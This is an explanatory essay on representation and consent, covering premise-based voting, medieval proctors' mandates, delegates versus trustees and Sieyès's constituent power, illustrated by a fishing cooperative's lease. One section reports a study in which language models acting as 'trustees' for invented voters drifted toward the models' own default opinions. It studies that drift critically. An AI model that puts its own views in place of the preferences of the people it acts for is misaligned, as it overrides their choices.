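Support for voting on each criterion ranged from 35%, when the job was unwanted and the criteria were compatible, to 52%, when the job was desirable and the criteria were hard to combine. Participants tended to favour whichever procedure was better for the employee. They also preferred the procedure they found simpler, which was usually a single vote on the profile. Simplicity had by far the largest statistical effect, but Bonnefon measured it by asking participants, who may have rated a procedure as simpler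 because they already liked it.

The wording of a question can change which result people accept. In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (2009), Bonnefon showed 260 people a similar table of judgments twice, with the same pattern of yeses and noes. The first table was about whether an employee was "competent and motivated", and the second was about whether he was "incompetent and unmotivated". With the positive wording, 61% accepted the result of voting on each quality separately, compared with 45% with the negative wording. A second experiment with 244 people replaced "and" with "or", and again more people chose the result that favoured the employee. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order could have contributed, though Bonnefon thinks this unlikely.

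The employees were imaginary, and the participants had no stake in the result. Directors with money at risk may behave differently, but they are probably at least as inclined to choose the procedure that gives the answer they like.

Some evidence also favours discussing the reasons first. Bonnefon cites research in which juries that began with the evidence worked more carefully and were more satisfied than juries that began with the verdict. In another experiment, people whose opinion had lost were more willing to accept the result if the group had considered the elements separately. A premise-based procedure might therefore help opponents of a lease accept it.

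### What to ask about a vote

Suppose the chair tells the buyer's agent that "the board voted five to two". This could be true even if the directors voted only on the price. The agent needs to know the exact question they answered, which the minutes should show.

If they voted on the conditions and never on the lease, the agent also needs to know whether they had agreed beforehand to let those votes decide. If they had, the four opponents have a reason to accept the result. They have very little reason to accept it if the chair announced the rule after counting the votes, because the chair could have picked it to get the lease through.

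Without an earlier rule, it seems safest to look for a vote on the lease itself. Consent gives permission for an act, and four of the seven directors have refused that permission, whatever they think about the price. But if the general meeting has instructed the board to grant a lease whenever the price is fair and the buyer reliable, the directors' job is to judge those two conditions, and their votes on the conditions decide the matter.

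The agent should also ask who set the agenda. A chair who divides a proposal into more conditions makes it easier to pass. With two conditions, each needs four of the seven votes, so at least one director must accept both and support the lease. With three conditions, the lease could pass with no supporters, as the pay sacrifice could in List and Pettit's company. A chair can also raise the conditions at separate meetings, before anyone has mentioned a lease.

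The same method could weaken members' protection over request (c). Suppose 150 members vote and a change to the catch shares needs two-thirds of them. A hundred might agree that fish stocks are falling, and a hundred that an equal cut is the fairest response if stocks are falling, while only 50 accept both statements and want the cut. Even if an agent saw two resolutions, each with exactly two-thirds in favour, it would still need a two-thirds vote for the cut itself.

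## What was handed over: full powers and the rule that what touches all needs the approval of all

Suppose the minutes prove that the board voted for the lease itself. The buyer's agent still does not know whether the board authorized the chair to sign those exact terms, to negotiate others, or only to report the vote. Medieval lawyers sorted such grants of power into grades so that they could tell when one person's word bound a town or a monastery in court. Popes and kings then used the same grades to raise taxes.

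### The proctor and his mandate

A *proctor* was someone who conducted lawsuits or other business for another person or body. The members of a cathedral chapter could not all appear in court, so the chapter sent a proctor with a written mandate. Post (1943), in *Plena Potestas and Consent in Medieval Assemblies*, traces the arrangement to Roman law, under which the sender had to accept a contract or a judgment if the proctor had honestly carried out the mandate.

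According to the canon lawyer Tancred, the mandate had to name the sender, state the business and promise that the sender would stand by whatever the proctor did. A seal or a notary authenticated the document, and if nobody recognized the seal, someone had to prove that it was genuine. The French jurist Beaumanoir advised opponents to answer a proctor only if his mandate was sufficient, because otherwise they could not be sure that the sender would have to pay if they won.

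### How much a mandate covered

A *general mandate* put the proctor in charge of all the sender's affairs, but it did not allow the proctor to settle a dispute or part with the sender's property. The standard commentary on the popes' legal rulings made an exception for produce and other things that spoil quickly, so a chair with a general mandate could have sold fresh herring but not the ice plant.

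For more serious acts, the proctor needed either a *special mandate*, which named the kind of act, or a general mandate that also granted "free administration". Under the *Digest*, a sixth-century collection of Roman jurists' opinions, a proctor with free administration could collect debts, replace an old debt with a new one and exchange property. Lawyers disagreed about whether *full power* (*plena potestas*), a phrase from another Roman text, required a special grant. Accursius thought free administration was enough. In the fourteenth century, Bartolus and Baldus treated several phrases as equivalent to full power, including one that granted power to do whatever the sender could do if present.

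Drafters tried to cover everything in one sentence. Pope Boniface VIII ruled that a mandate for all business, "even if it requires a special mandate", gave no power to do anything that required one. But if the drafter named at least one such act and then added the general clause, the proctor could do the unnamed ones too. The rule looks arbitrary, though naming one serious act at least showed that the sender had serious acts in mind.

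A thirteenth-century form from Beauvais avoids the problem by granting both specific and general powers. It gives a clerk called Odo a special mandate to litigate, settle, collect debts, swear oaths and appoint a substitute, and adds full power to do whatever his employer could do in person.

Even full power had limits. Baldus held that it never included gifts, squandering or crime.

A careful medieval buyer would probably have wanted a special mandate naming the ten-year lease, because it is a serious commitment even though it is not a sale. A chair with free administration could perhaps have signed without that mandate. Baldus's limit would then matter if the rent was so low that the lease amounted to a gift, so a buyer offered the plant for a token rent has reason to question whether the chair has the power to make that offer.

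### When the proctor cheats

Full power also changed who bore the loss when a proctor misbehaved. Under Justinian's *Code*, a sixth-century collection of imperial laws, a proctor who exceeded a mandate for one matter did not bind the sender. Hobbes later gave a similar rule about the limits of a commission. But if the proctor had full power, the court's judgment stood even if he had acted fraudulently, and the sender's remedy was to sue him. The jurist Odofredus applied this to a proctor who colluded with the other side. Azo held a proctor with free administration liable for carelessness as well as fraud.

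So an outsider who dealt with a proctor bore the risk that the proctor would exceed a narrow mandate, but the sender bore the risk that he would abuse full power. This is sensible up to a point, because the sender chose the proctor and no court could reopen every case in which the loser blamed his own representative. It is harder to justify when the proctor colluded with the opponent, because the opponent keeps the winnings and the sender may have to sue a proctor who has already spent the bribe.

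The Roman text concerns court judgments, and its reasons are weaker for a contract, where no judge has heard both sides. Holding the members to a cheap lease would be strange if the buyer had bribed the chair to sign it. The ordinary rule of mandate also supports this view, since it bound the sender to contracts that the proctor had made honestly.

A sender could also withdraw a mandate, but the new document had to reach the judges and the other side before the final decision. Hobbes's rules give outsiders no such protection.

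### From church councils to Parliament

Proctors attended assemblies as well as courts. Pope Innocent III summoned the proctors of cathedral chapters to the Fourth Lateran Council of 1215. The chapters of the province of Sens, in France, complained to his successor, Honorius III, when their archbishop and bishops refused to admit their proctors to a provincial council. Honorius ordered the bishops to invite the chapters and admit their proctors, especially for business that concerned the chapters (Condorelli 2013, *Quod omnes tangit, debet ab omnibus approbari*).

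Edward I of England required representatives to have full powers in 1295, when he wanted help against a threatened French invasion. Fordham's *Three Summonses to the Parliament of 1295* gives his letters in translation. He told the sheriff of Northamptonshire to have two knights elected for the county and two representatives for each city and borough. They were to bring "full and sufficient power" for themselves and their communities, so that the business would not remain unfinished "for defect of this power". Without it, a knight could have said that he had to consult his county first, and the king would have had to wait for every county to answer.

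Edward's letters invited the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Earl of Cornwall to consider and ordain measures with him, whereas the knights and townsmen needed power only to do what the common counsel ordained.

Møller (2018), in *The Ecclesiastical Roots of Representation and Consent*, argues that these practices began in the church after the reforms of the eleventh century and moved to kingdoms in the thirteenth and fourteenth. The evidence is a comparison of when church and lay assemblies first adopted proctors and consent. Møller attributes the spread to the church's dominant position in medieval society and to the many areas in which clergy and laymen interacted.

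The order of events alone cannot show that kings copied bishops, because both could draw on Roman law. Feudal law had also long had its own principle of consent, although Post notes that it mainly benefited the magnates. The letters of 1295 are more direct evidence of a shared practice, because Edward demanded the same "full and sufficient power" from the clergy's proctors and the knights of the shire in letters sent within a few days of each other.

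### Did full power limit the king?

Historians disagree about whether this power strengthened the communities or the king. J. G. Edwards argued in 1934 that the king wanted it partly to secure consent to taxes, but that it became one of the two roots of Parliament's legal sovereignty, along with Parliament's character as a high court. If a county's knights could bind it, both their agreement and their refusal mattered. On the opposing view, the consent was involuntary, since the representatives came with power to accept whatever the government decided.

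Post rejected both views after studying what the phrase meant to lawyers of the time. A proctor with full power in a lawsuit could contest every point, but the judgment still bound the sender. Similarly, the king had to summon the communities and explain why he needed money, and their representatives could argue about the amount, but they could not lawfully refuse if he proved that the kingdom was in danger. He usually could, because the government controlled the news. In 1294 and 1295 Edward and Philip IV of France each accused the other of aggression and obtained a tax.

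This is a convincing account of the law, but kings sometimes did have to prove the danger. Post mentions that English magnates and prelates refused Henry III money, arguing that he had too little evidence that the French king was about to break a truce. Most towns were less powerful and would have found it harder to challenge a king's evidence.

Elizabeth Brown later studied the question through records of what communities did. Decoster (2016), in *L'usage de la plena potestas dans les assemblées médiévales*, credits Post with showing how widely rulers could use full power, and Brown with showing how well the governed had mastered the techniques of representation. The two findings are compatible, since a town could accept that full power would bind it and avoid granting it for that reason.

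### Instructions and reporting back

In 1303 the chapter of Nîmes gave its proctor power to appear, negotiate and report back, which would have left the chapter free to refuse later, but the mandate was rejected as insufficient. Other French communities won delays because they had to consult people whose interests were also at stake. In Catalonia, a royal statute of 1358 forbade limited mandates in any court.

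Senders could also give a proctor both full power and separate instructions. Many modern constitutions forbid voters to impose such instructions on members of parliament. A royal summons of 1306, reproduced in The ORB, an online reference work on the Middle Ages, let the Earl of Oxford send attorneys in his place if they had "sufficient authority and instructions". The king wanted attorneys who could bind the earl and also knew the earl's views.

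When the pope told the English clergy in 1226 to give Henry III a share of their income, the chapter of Salisbury gave its proctors detailed written instructions. They were to argue for a twentieth and agree to no more than a sixth. They were also to ask what would happen if individual canons refused to pay what the majority had approved, and to get a guarantee that the grant would not set a precedent. The assembly settled on a sixteenth, which was more than the chapter had hoped to pay but well within its limit.

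If they had agreed to a fifth, the chapter would presumably have had a complaint against them, but it might still have had to pay. That would have depended on whether the limit was in the mandate or only in private instructions. The buyer's agent faces the same uncertainty if the board has privately told the chair to accept no less than a certain rent.

Limiting a mandate did not always protect the group either. In 1264 a writer at Reims, perhaps called Drogo, complained that proctors of French chapters had exceeded their powers by granting a tenth to a papal legate. The legate, who wanted the money, had himself decided what their mandates meant. An agent that reads the chair's mandate for a buyer who wants the ice plant has a similar conflict of interest, and should be wary if it finds that the mandate grants exactly the power its client needs.

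Powers could also fail to cover new business. In 1283 the proctors of the clergy of Canterbury province declined to answer a second royal request for money because those who sent them had known only about the first. The archbishop gave them time to consult. If the buyer halfway through the talks adds an option to purchase the plant, the chair has an equally good reason to go back to the board.

### What touches all

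A proctor could not receive more power than the sender had. This matters when a chair claims full power over something that belongs to the members individually. Medieval lawyers applied the maxim *quod omnes tangit*, "what touches all must be approved by all", to such cases.

The maxim began as a rule in Justinian's *Code* that guardians who jointly managed one child's property could end the arrangement only if all of them agreed. In the late twelfth century, church lawyers started to apply the phrase to other matters. One anonymous writer used it to ask whether all the judges of the church should condemn a heretical pope, and Bernard of Pavia applied it to the decisions of cathedral chapters. By 1298 it was among the general rules of law at the end of Boniface VIII's law book.

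Liberty Fund's *Magna Carta* concedes that a cynic could call the move from guardians to parliaments "an artificial stretch", but argues that medieval lawyers saw a general principle of fair procedure in the text and extended it to cases that ancient Rome had never faced. Musci (2025), in *Quod omnes tangit, ab omnibus tractari et approbari debet*, warns against reading democracy back into the Roman sources, which applied the idea to people who held particular rights, such as rights to water, and never to the people as a whole.

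Edward I quoted the maxim in his 1295 letter to the Archbishop of Canterbury. He called it "a most just law" and added that a common danger called for a common remedy, saying that the French king meant to destroy the English language. Edward was using a rule that had protected each guardian from being bypassed as a reason for the clergy to attend and help pay for a war.

It could even bind those who stayed away. The historian S. B. Chrimes objected that if full power came from each community, it could not explain why Parliament bound places that had sent nobody. Post replied that such places were in default, like a defendant who ignores a summons, provided the king had properly summoned the whole realm. A member who skips the general meeting is in a similar position, but only if the notice reached him and mentioned the lease.

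### As individuals or as a body

Taken literally, the maxim would let any one person block any decision. Bernard of Pavia avoided this by requiring a chapter to seek everyone's consent but letting the majority prevail unless the minority had a reasonable cause for dissent. That exception could work only if a higher authority could judge the minority's reasons.

Condorelli traces a more precise solution through the commentaries of Bernard of Parma and Dino del Mugello, who distinguished what is common to several people *as individuals* from what is common to them *as a body*. If several people own a field, they must all agree to grant a neighbour a right of way across it. But when a corporate body decides its own business, the majority's act counts as the act of all. Civil lawyers added that every member had to be summoned and that two-thirds had to attend.

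The canon lawyer Johannes Andreae tested the distinction on acolytes, junior clergy who were still free to marry. He held that the pope could impose chastity on future acolytes but not on existing ones. Bartholomew of Brescia had thought the pope's fullness of power extended to both. Andreae's answer protects a right someone already holds, even from a lawmaker whom nobody on earth could overrule.

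The distinction survives in the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* of 1983. A collegial body normally decides by a majority of those present, provided most of its members attend, but what touches all "as individuals" needs the approval of all. The body's statutes can provide otherwise.

### The lease and the catch shares

For request (b), the result of the test depends on who owns the ice plant. If the cooperative owns it, a majority can approve the lease. Bernard of Parma listed the disposal of property among the acts that needed only a majority, as long as the absent members had received a summons. If the 300 members own the plant as individuals, as the aggregate theory holds, the lease looks more like the right of way across the field. One fisherman could then stop it, unless the articles he accepted let a majority decide.

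Under request (c), each catch share belongs to a particular member, so each member whose share shrinks would have to agree. A chair with full power from the cooperative could not agree for them, because the cooperative itself had no power to do so. Drogo made a similar argument about the tenth of 1264. He argued that if the chapters owed it, they should pay from their common funds, since nobody had asked the individual canons and they had promised nothing. But Post points out that judges could treat the proctors' consent as binding the members individually as well, and Drogo's complaint seems to have achieved nothing.

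Bernard of Parma discussed a case even closer to the fishermen's, in which a chapter had made a statute about how to divide the income that supported its canons. Bernard thought a majority could decide matters the chapter had to deal with, such as elections. A statute of this kind was optional, so every canon had to consent, and they had to do so as a body. By that standard, a majority could not cut catch shares merely because it preferred a different division.

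It is less clear what Bernard would have said if the fish were disappearing and the boats had to cut their catch or soon have nothing to catch. The majority could call the cut a necessity, and the members would then argue about whether it was one, as the clergy did when kings and popes asked for money.

Under a unanimity rule, one stubborn member out of 300 could block a cut that would save everyone's livelihood. Japan's two-thirds rule for fishery rights avoids this. Someone who accepts the medieval distinction can accept such a threshold if members knew about it when they joined. Andreae's treatment of the acolytes suggests another option, giving future members smaller shares and leaving existing members' shares unchanged, though that may be too slow for a failing stock.

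The new voting rule does not fit neatly into either category. A higher quorum for meetings mainly concerns the body, but a rule that gave every large boat two votes would also take some voting power from each owner of a small one.

### Representing people who sent nobody

The individual test works only when the individuals can be asked. From 1378 the Catholic Church had two rival popes, and someone had to decide between them. Conrad of Gelnhausen and Heinrich of Langenstein argued for a general council on the ground that what touches all must be dealt with by all, "or on behalf of all". Nobody could assemble every Christian, and ordinary Christians had not sent proctors with mandates. The American Interest's *The Catholic Invention of Representative Government* (2019) credits the defenders of such councils with the first systematic theory of representative government.

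The historian Brian Tierney distinguished three meanings of *repraesentatio* in the councils of this period. In the first, a whole community was figuratively present in the person of its head. In the second, an assembly represented a society by mirroring its varied parts. In the third, representatives acted by delegation or authorization, as proctors did.

The cooperative might be represented in all three ways. Its chair embodies it when he opens the harbour festival, a committee of skippers from large and small boats mirrors it, and a board resolution authorizes someone to sign. The buyer's agent could not learn from the festival or the make-up of the committee whether the chair can grant a ten-year lease, though members may care a great deal about both.

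## How freely the representative may decide: delegates and trustees

Suppose the board has authorized the chair to lease out the ice plant for up to ten years, at a rent the chair thinks fair. Before the signing, 170 of the 300 members send a letter saying they want a lease of at most five years. The chair has studied the accounts and believes that only a ten-year lease will pay for new compressors. The letter is not a resolution of the general meeting, so the chair still has the power to sign for ten years. Full power in the medieval sense would leave the same difficulty, because it settles whether the members are bound but gives little guidance on how the chair ought to choose.

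A *delegate* decides as the represented have instructed or would themselves decide, while a *trustee* decides by personal judgment of what is best. Pitkin called the dispute over whether a representative should be a delegate or a trustee the "mandate-independence controversy".

### Burke at Bristol

The best-known defence of the trustee comes from the politician and writer Edmund Burke. Until 1774 Burke sat in the House of Commons for Wendover, where the voters were Lord Verney's tenants and voted as he told them. Burke then won one of the two seats for Bristol, Britain's second most important port, whose voters had opinions of their own. The city's other member told them that he favoured the "coercive authority" of their instructions, but Burke rejected that authority in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given after the poll had closed.

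Burke accepted that a representative should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and always prefer their interest to his own. But he thought the representative also owes them his judgment, and betrays them if he "sacrifices it" to their opinion. Burke held that this judgment was a trust from Providence, which the voters had not given the representative and could not command.

Burke's political argument is stronger. He said that the voters' will ought to prevail if government were only a matter of will, but he thought that making laws was a matter of reason. When voters instruct their representative, he argued, they settle the result before the discussion has begun, and the people who decide may be three hundred miles from the people who hear the arguments.

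Burke also saw Parliament as the deliberative assembly of one nation with one interest, not "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests". In his view, the man Bristol elected became a member of Parliament rather than of Bristol. If Bristol wanted something evidently opposed to the good of everyone else, he should be no more willing than any other member to help it.

The argument about discussion applies fairly well to the ice plant if the 170 members wrote without knowing what compressors cost. But it supports the chair only while the members lack that information. The chair could send them the accounts tonight and ask again, which Burke could not easily have done from Westminster. Members can also give conditional instructions, such as "five years, unless repairs cost more than a certain sum".

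The argument about a single interest assumes that the group has one, which Burke's opponents would deny. If a long lease helps people with large boats and hurts people with small ones, a chair who claims to pursue the good of the whole may be siding with the people with large boats.

### The case for binding instructions

The basic case for instructing the chair is that the members have to live with the lease for ten years, and the chair's judgment may be poor or self-serving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate position most strongly with James Madison, a drafter of the United States Constitution, who warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Madison does not fit the position perfectly, because he also hoped that elected representatives would "refine and enlarge the public views". He relied mainly on a large population with differing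 preferences to dilute the harm done by bad representatives.

Instructions make negotiation harder. If the members forbid a lease longer than five years and the buyer forbids one shorter than eight, their representatives cannot reach an agreement, even if most members would rather have an eight-year lease than none.

France had a larger version of this problem in 1789. Deputies came to the Estates-General, the assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, with written instructions from their electors. Some nobles had orders to insist that the three estates vote separately, and cited these orders as a reason not to vote in the new National Assembly. In July the Assembly refused to let such instructions hold up its work or weaken its decrees, which in effect annulled them. The constitution of 1791 then prohibited giving representatives any mandate, on the principle that they represented the whole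 nation, not a particular department. The French constitution of 1958 still declares binding mandates void.

The Assembly had a good practical reason, since it could not write a constitution if deputies had to keep consulting their districts. But it also freed its members from limits their own electors had set. Under Hobbes's rule for limited commissions, anything a deputy did beyond those limits would have been the deputy's own act.

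Representatives remain accountable to voters even when instructions are banned. In their *Introduction* to an encyclopedia of political representation, Freire, Önnudóttir and colleagues describe trustees as accountable at periodic elections for how they used their discretion. Burke's voters could not tell him how to vote, but they could refuse to re-elect him.

### Presidential electors

Some representatives have almost no discretion. Americans who vote for a president are formally choosing electors, who then cast the votes that count. In 2016 three electors in Washington State broke their pledges to vote for Hillary Clinton and voted for Colin Powell. They hoped enough electors from states Donald Trump had carried would also defect to deny him a majority and send the choice to the House of Representatives. Only seven electors nationwide broke their pledges, and Washington fined the three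 $1,000 each.

In *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020), the US Supreme Court upheld the fines against the three electors. They had argued that words such as "elector" and "vote" imply a free choice. The Court replied that someone who always votes as his spouse or union tells him to is still voting, as is a proxy who follows clear instructions. It also pointed to the early constitutions of Maryland and Kentucky, under which electors chose state senators and had to swear to follow their "judgment and conscience". The drafters of the federal Constitution knew of Maryland's system but wrote nothing similar. They gave the states the power to appoint electors, and the Court held that this includes the power to set conditions.

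Alexander Hamilton expected electors to deliberate, but practice went the other way almost at once. When a Federalist elector voted for Thomas Jefferson in 1796, a Federalist voter complained, "I chuse him to act, not to think." By the Court's account, electors have cast only about 180 faithless votes out of more than 23,000. The office therefore changed from something like a trustee's into a delegate's. The Constitution never said which it was, so a reader could not learn from the text alone how much freedom electors really had.

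Burke's best argument hardly applies to presidential electors, because they meet separately in their own states to cast ballots, so there is no national debate for an instruction to pre-empt. This suggests that how much freedom a representative should have depends on the job. A chair needs some freedom to negotiate but very little to deliver the result of a members' ballot.

Even electors may need discretion when something unexpected happens. More than a third of all faithless votes were cast in 1872, when the Democratic nominee, Horace Greeley, died shortly after Election Day. Some states now release electors from their pledges if the candidate dies.

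The method of enforcement matters to outsiders. Congress has counted faithless votes, so a fine punishes the elector but leaves the vote standing. Washington State has since dropped its fine and now replaces a faithless elector. A cooperative might similarly punish a chair who signs a lease against instructions but let the buyer keep the lease, or it might make the signature ineffective, so that the buyer has no lease.

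### Pitkin's answer

Pitkin thought "both sides are right" as far as the controversy is about what "representation" means. The representative must really act, and someone who only passes on messages does not. But the represented must also in some sense act through the representative, and it is hard to say that members do so when their chair ignores them.

Her solution, which became the core of her idea of substantive representation, is that the representative must act in the interest of the represented and be responsive to their wishes. The represented need not have expressed a wish about every decision, but their wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant", and the two sides should not be in serious and persistent conflict.

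This seems right about ordinary cases. It lets the chair agree to a maintenance clause that no member has thought about, and it allows for occasional disagreement. It is less useful once 170 members have objected to the term of the lease, because the chair must then go against either their wishes or the chair's own view of their interest. "Persistent" is also a standard for judging a chair's record over several years, but the buyer's agent is looking at one decision.

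### Rehfeld's three distinctions

In *Representation Rethought* (2009), the political scientist Andrew Rehfeld argues that the usual debate conflates the representative's aims, source of judgment and responsiveness. A representative may aim at the good of all or of a part, and may rely on their own judgment or a third party's. Responsiveness is how much sanctions, usually the prospect of losing the next election, affect what the representative does.

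Treating responsiveness as simply low or high gives eight combinations. On the cooperative's board, they might look like this:

| Whose good? | Whose judgment? | Response to sanctions | A director who... |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Own | Low | works out what is best for the cooperative and ignores the next election |
| All | Own | High | does the same, but backs down if it could cost her seat |
| All | Another's | Low | follows the accountant's view of what is best for the cooperative, whatever voters think |
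| All | Another's | High | follows the members' view of what is best for the cooperative, for fear of losing her seat |
| Part | Own | Low | works out what is best for the small boats and ignores the next election |
| Part | Own | High | does the same, but backs down if it could cost her seat |
| Part | Another's | Low | obeys the small-boat owners because she thinks she should |
| Part | Another's | High | obeys the small-boat owners because they could remove her |

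Burke's trustee is in the first row, and the usual idea of a delegate is in the last. The other six rows are harder to classify.

Small-boat owners elected the director in the fifth row, and most of them want the lease because they need the money. She votes against it because she expects the buyer to serve the large boats first when ice is short. She is about to retire, so her voters' anger does not worry her. She resembles a trustee because she relies on her own judgment, and a delegate because she is looking after one group. Burke would have approved of her independence but not of her aim to serve one group.

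The distinctions also reveal a gap in Burke's speech. He argues that members should use their own judgment because they should seek the national good, but the conclusion does not follow. Bristol's voters could have considered carefully what was good for the whole country and instructed him to vote for it. Burke could still have objected that they had not heard the debate, but not that their instruction came from local prejudice.

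A representative can also defer to someone who is not a constituent. A director who does whatever the accountant advises follows neither the members' instructions nor her own judgment, so she is neither a delegate nor a trustee.

### Promises, forecasts and character

Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, instead classifies representation by what connects a representative to the represented. In *promissory* representation, voters judge representatives by their campaign promises. In *anticipatory* representation, a representative does what voters are likely to reward at the next election. For example, a director might support an unpopular lease because she expects members to like it once the rent comes in.

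*Gyroscopic* representatives act on their own experience and convictions. Members who distrust outside buyers can elect someone who has always shared that distrust, and then let her decide on her own. In *surrogate* representation, a legislator represents people outside the district, who have no vote there. For example, a director might speak up for the deckhands, who are not members of the cooperative.

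Mansbridge argues that the three newer forms do not meet the standard of accountability that suits promises, and that each needs its own standards. In later work she develops the idea behind the gyroscopic form. If members can find a chair who already wants what they want, they may do better to put their effort into choosing well than into monitoring and punishing the chair. The chair would still owe them an explanation of his or her actions.

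Many small organizations run this way, and it can work well for members, but an outsider has little to inspect. The buyer's agent can look up a promise but cannot easily tell whether the chair shares the members' outlook.

### What legislators do with voters' opinions

Political scientists have often measured how closely representatives' votes match their constituents' opinions. Freire and colleagues summarize a well-known 1963 study in which Warren Miller and Donald Stokes found a robust correlation in the United States Congress on civil rights, a much weaker one on social welfare and an even weaker one on foreign policy. The same representative may therefore act much like a delegate on one subject and like a trustee on another.

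A correlation between representatives' votes and their constituents' opinions cannot show why the two match. The voters may have chosen someone who already agreed with them, as in gyroscopic representation. An experiment that changes what representatives know can come closer to identifying the reason.

For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a summer 2008 special session. They then sent half of the state's legislators, chosen at random, the survey results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want to be more responsive than they usually manage to be.

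Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, points out that the original analysis did not account for legislators sharing the results with each other. If those who received the results passed on useful information to colleagues who had not, the two groups would have become more alike, and a simple comparison would understate the effect.

The experiment shows that representatives and voters can diverge without either intending it, because the representatives do not know what voters want. A chair may sincerely promise to follow the members yet have little idea what most of them want. The experiment does not show that the legislators thought of themselves as delegates, since a trustee who gives constituents' wishes "great weight", as Burke recommended, or a legislator worried about re-election could also change a vote on learning what constituents want. It also concerned spending proposals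 in a single session, and votes on civil rights or war might have produced a different result.

### Language models as delegates and trustees

An AI system that votes or recommends on someone's behalf can likewise follow the person's expressed preferences or reason about the person's interests. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using four older language models. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans and had each model vote on policy proposals on these people's behalf. Some proposals were contested, such as raising the minimum wage. Others concerned five topics on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination.

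As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no. In one version it gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, u₀ to u₅. The researchers combined the scores using a weight α between 0 and 1:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The trustee voted yes if the total for yes was higher. With α near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, and with a smaller α it counts for less.

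Suppose a policy is costly at first and pays off later, so that yes scores 30, 40, 60, 70, 70 and 70 over six periods, while no scores 60 and then 50 in each later period. With the discount factor α at 1, yes wins by 340 to 310. With α at 0.5, no wins by about 108 to 80. The estimates are the same in both cases, so the vote depends on how patient somebody has decided the voter should be. A second version of the trustee made this choice more explicit by weighting one short-term score against one long-term score.

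The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every proposal, without any biography, and called this its default. On contested proposals, trustees that gave heavy weight to the long term agreed with the default more often than delegates did:

| Model | Delegate votes matching the default | Long-term trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
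| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration to the United States rose from 59% to 92%. Shifts varied greatly by party and income. Agreement with the default on contested proposals rose from 19% to nearly 62% among imaginary Republicans but fell from 92% to 86% among Democrats. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% among people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000.

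On topics where experts agree, trustee votes generally moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, as its answers on tariffs and modified food changed with the wording.

Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off between better-informed decisions and bias. But the models' defaults matched the expert position on every expert topic. A model that replaced the voter's opinion with its own would have produced the same improvement, so the result is weak evidence that the trustees reasoned well about anyone's interests. A better test would use questions that the model gets wrong by default.

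A language model invented these voters, so the results cannot settle the matter. Nobody can check a delegate's prediction against what a voter really wanted, and the Republican figure of 19% may partly reflect how the model portrays Republicans. A trustee's decision cannot turn out well or badly for an invented voter, and the voter cannot object to it. Fulay and colleagues recommend repeating the work with real people and asking whether they would endorse a trustee once they understood the trade-off.

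That last step matters most for consent, because even a perfect prediction that the members would accept the ice plant lease does not mean they have instructed anyone to accept it.

### What a listener should look for

If the chair is a delegate, the buyer's agent should look for the instruction and compare it with the lease. The chair's opinion that ten years is best for everyone is irrelevant. If the instruction doesn't cover something important, the chair should go back and ask the group.

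A trustee may have no instructions, so the agent should look for the scope of the chair's discretion, including the subjects it covers, the longest lease it allows and anything the members have reserved for themselves. If the board's resolution made the chair a trustee for leases of up to ten years, the letter from the 170 members does not cancel that power, but it is a good reason for the chair to explain the compressors to them before signing.

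A conflict of interest also matters more with a trustee. Suppose the buyer has quietly promised the chair a job. A delegate who signs exactly the lease the members chose has still carried out their decision, but a trustee who signs because of the job has not given them the honest judgment they relied on, even if the terms are within the limits. An agent that knows of the promise should not treat the trustee's signature as settling whether the members agreed.

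Many grants of authority combine the two roles. If the general meeting fixed the term at five years and left the rent to the chair, the chair would be a delegate on the term and a trustee on the rent. The agent would need to check the term against the meeting's decision and the rent against any limits the meeting had set.

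## What an officeholder cannot give away: constituent and constituted powers

A chair with complete discretion over the ice plant still holds that discretion under the cooperative's rules, including the rule that gives members their votes. In request (c), the buyer asks the chair to change that rule as well as the catch shares. If the chair could agree to this, someone appointed by the members could decide how the members appoint and remove every later chair.

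The French priest and politician Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès made the classic argument against such a power in *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789), which the collection *Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès* (2014) reprints in English. He distinguished *constituent power*, the power to make or replace a constitution, from *constituted powers*, the offices that a constitution creates.

### Why delegates cannot rewrite their own mandate

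In 1788 Louis XVI agreed to summon the Estates-General, which had not met for more than a century and a half. Many of the clergy and nobles wanted each of the three orders to vote separately, so that they could outvote the commoners two to one. Sieyès complained that this would give 200,000 privileged people two-thirds of the votes in a nation of 26 million. The Estates-General could hardly settle this dispute about its own voting rules.

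Sieyès answers by imagining how a political society develops. At first, some individuals wish to unite, and this wish alone makes them a nation. They then discuss their common needs and decide together how to meet them. Eventually they are too many and too scattered to do so in person, so they put a few of themselves in charge of what public order requires.

These few receive only part of the nation's power and hold it in trust, so Sieyès concludes that they cannot change its limits. If a fishmonger lets an assistant spend £100, the assistant can't raise the limit to £1,000. Similarly, a legislature can make laws about theft or taxes, but it cannot decide what its own powers are.

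Sieyès puts only natural law above the nation itself, so the nation, unlike its officeholders, can replace its constitution whenever it likes and by any procedure. He argues that it could not bind itself to a constitution even if it tried, since a contract with oneself has only one party, who can always cancel it. Trying would also be dangerous, because a tyrant who held power briefly could write procedures that left the people no way to object.

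The argument about contracts is weaker than it looks. A rule that constitutional changes need two-thirds of the vote defines what counts as the nation's decision, so it is not much like a promise. Without some such rule, nobody could tell whether the nation had cancelled anything.

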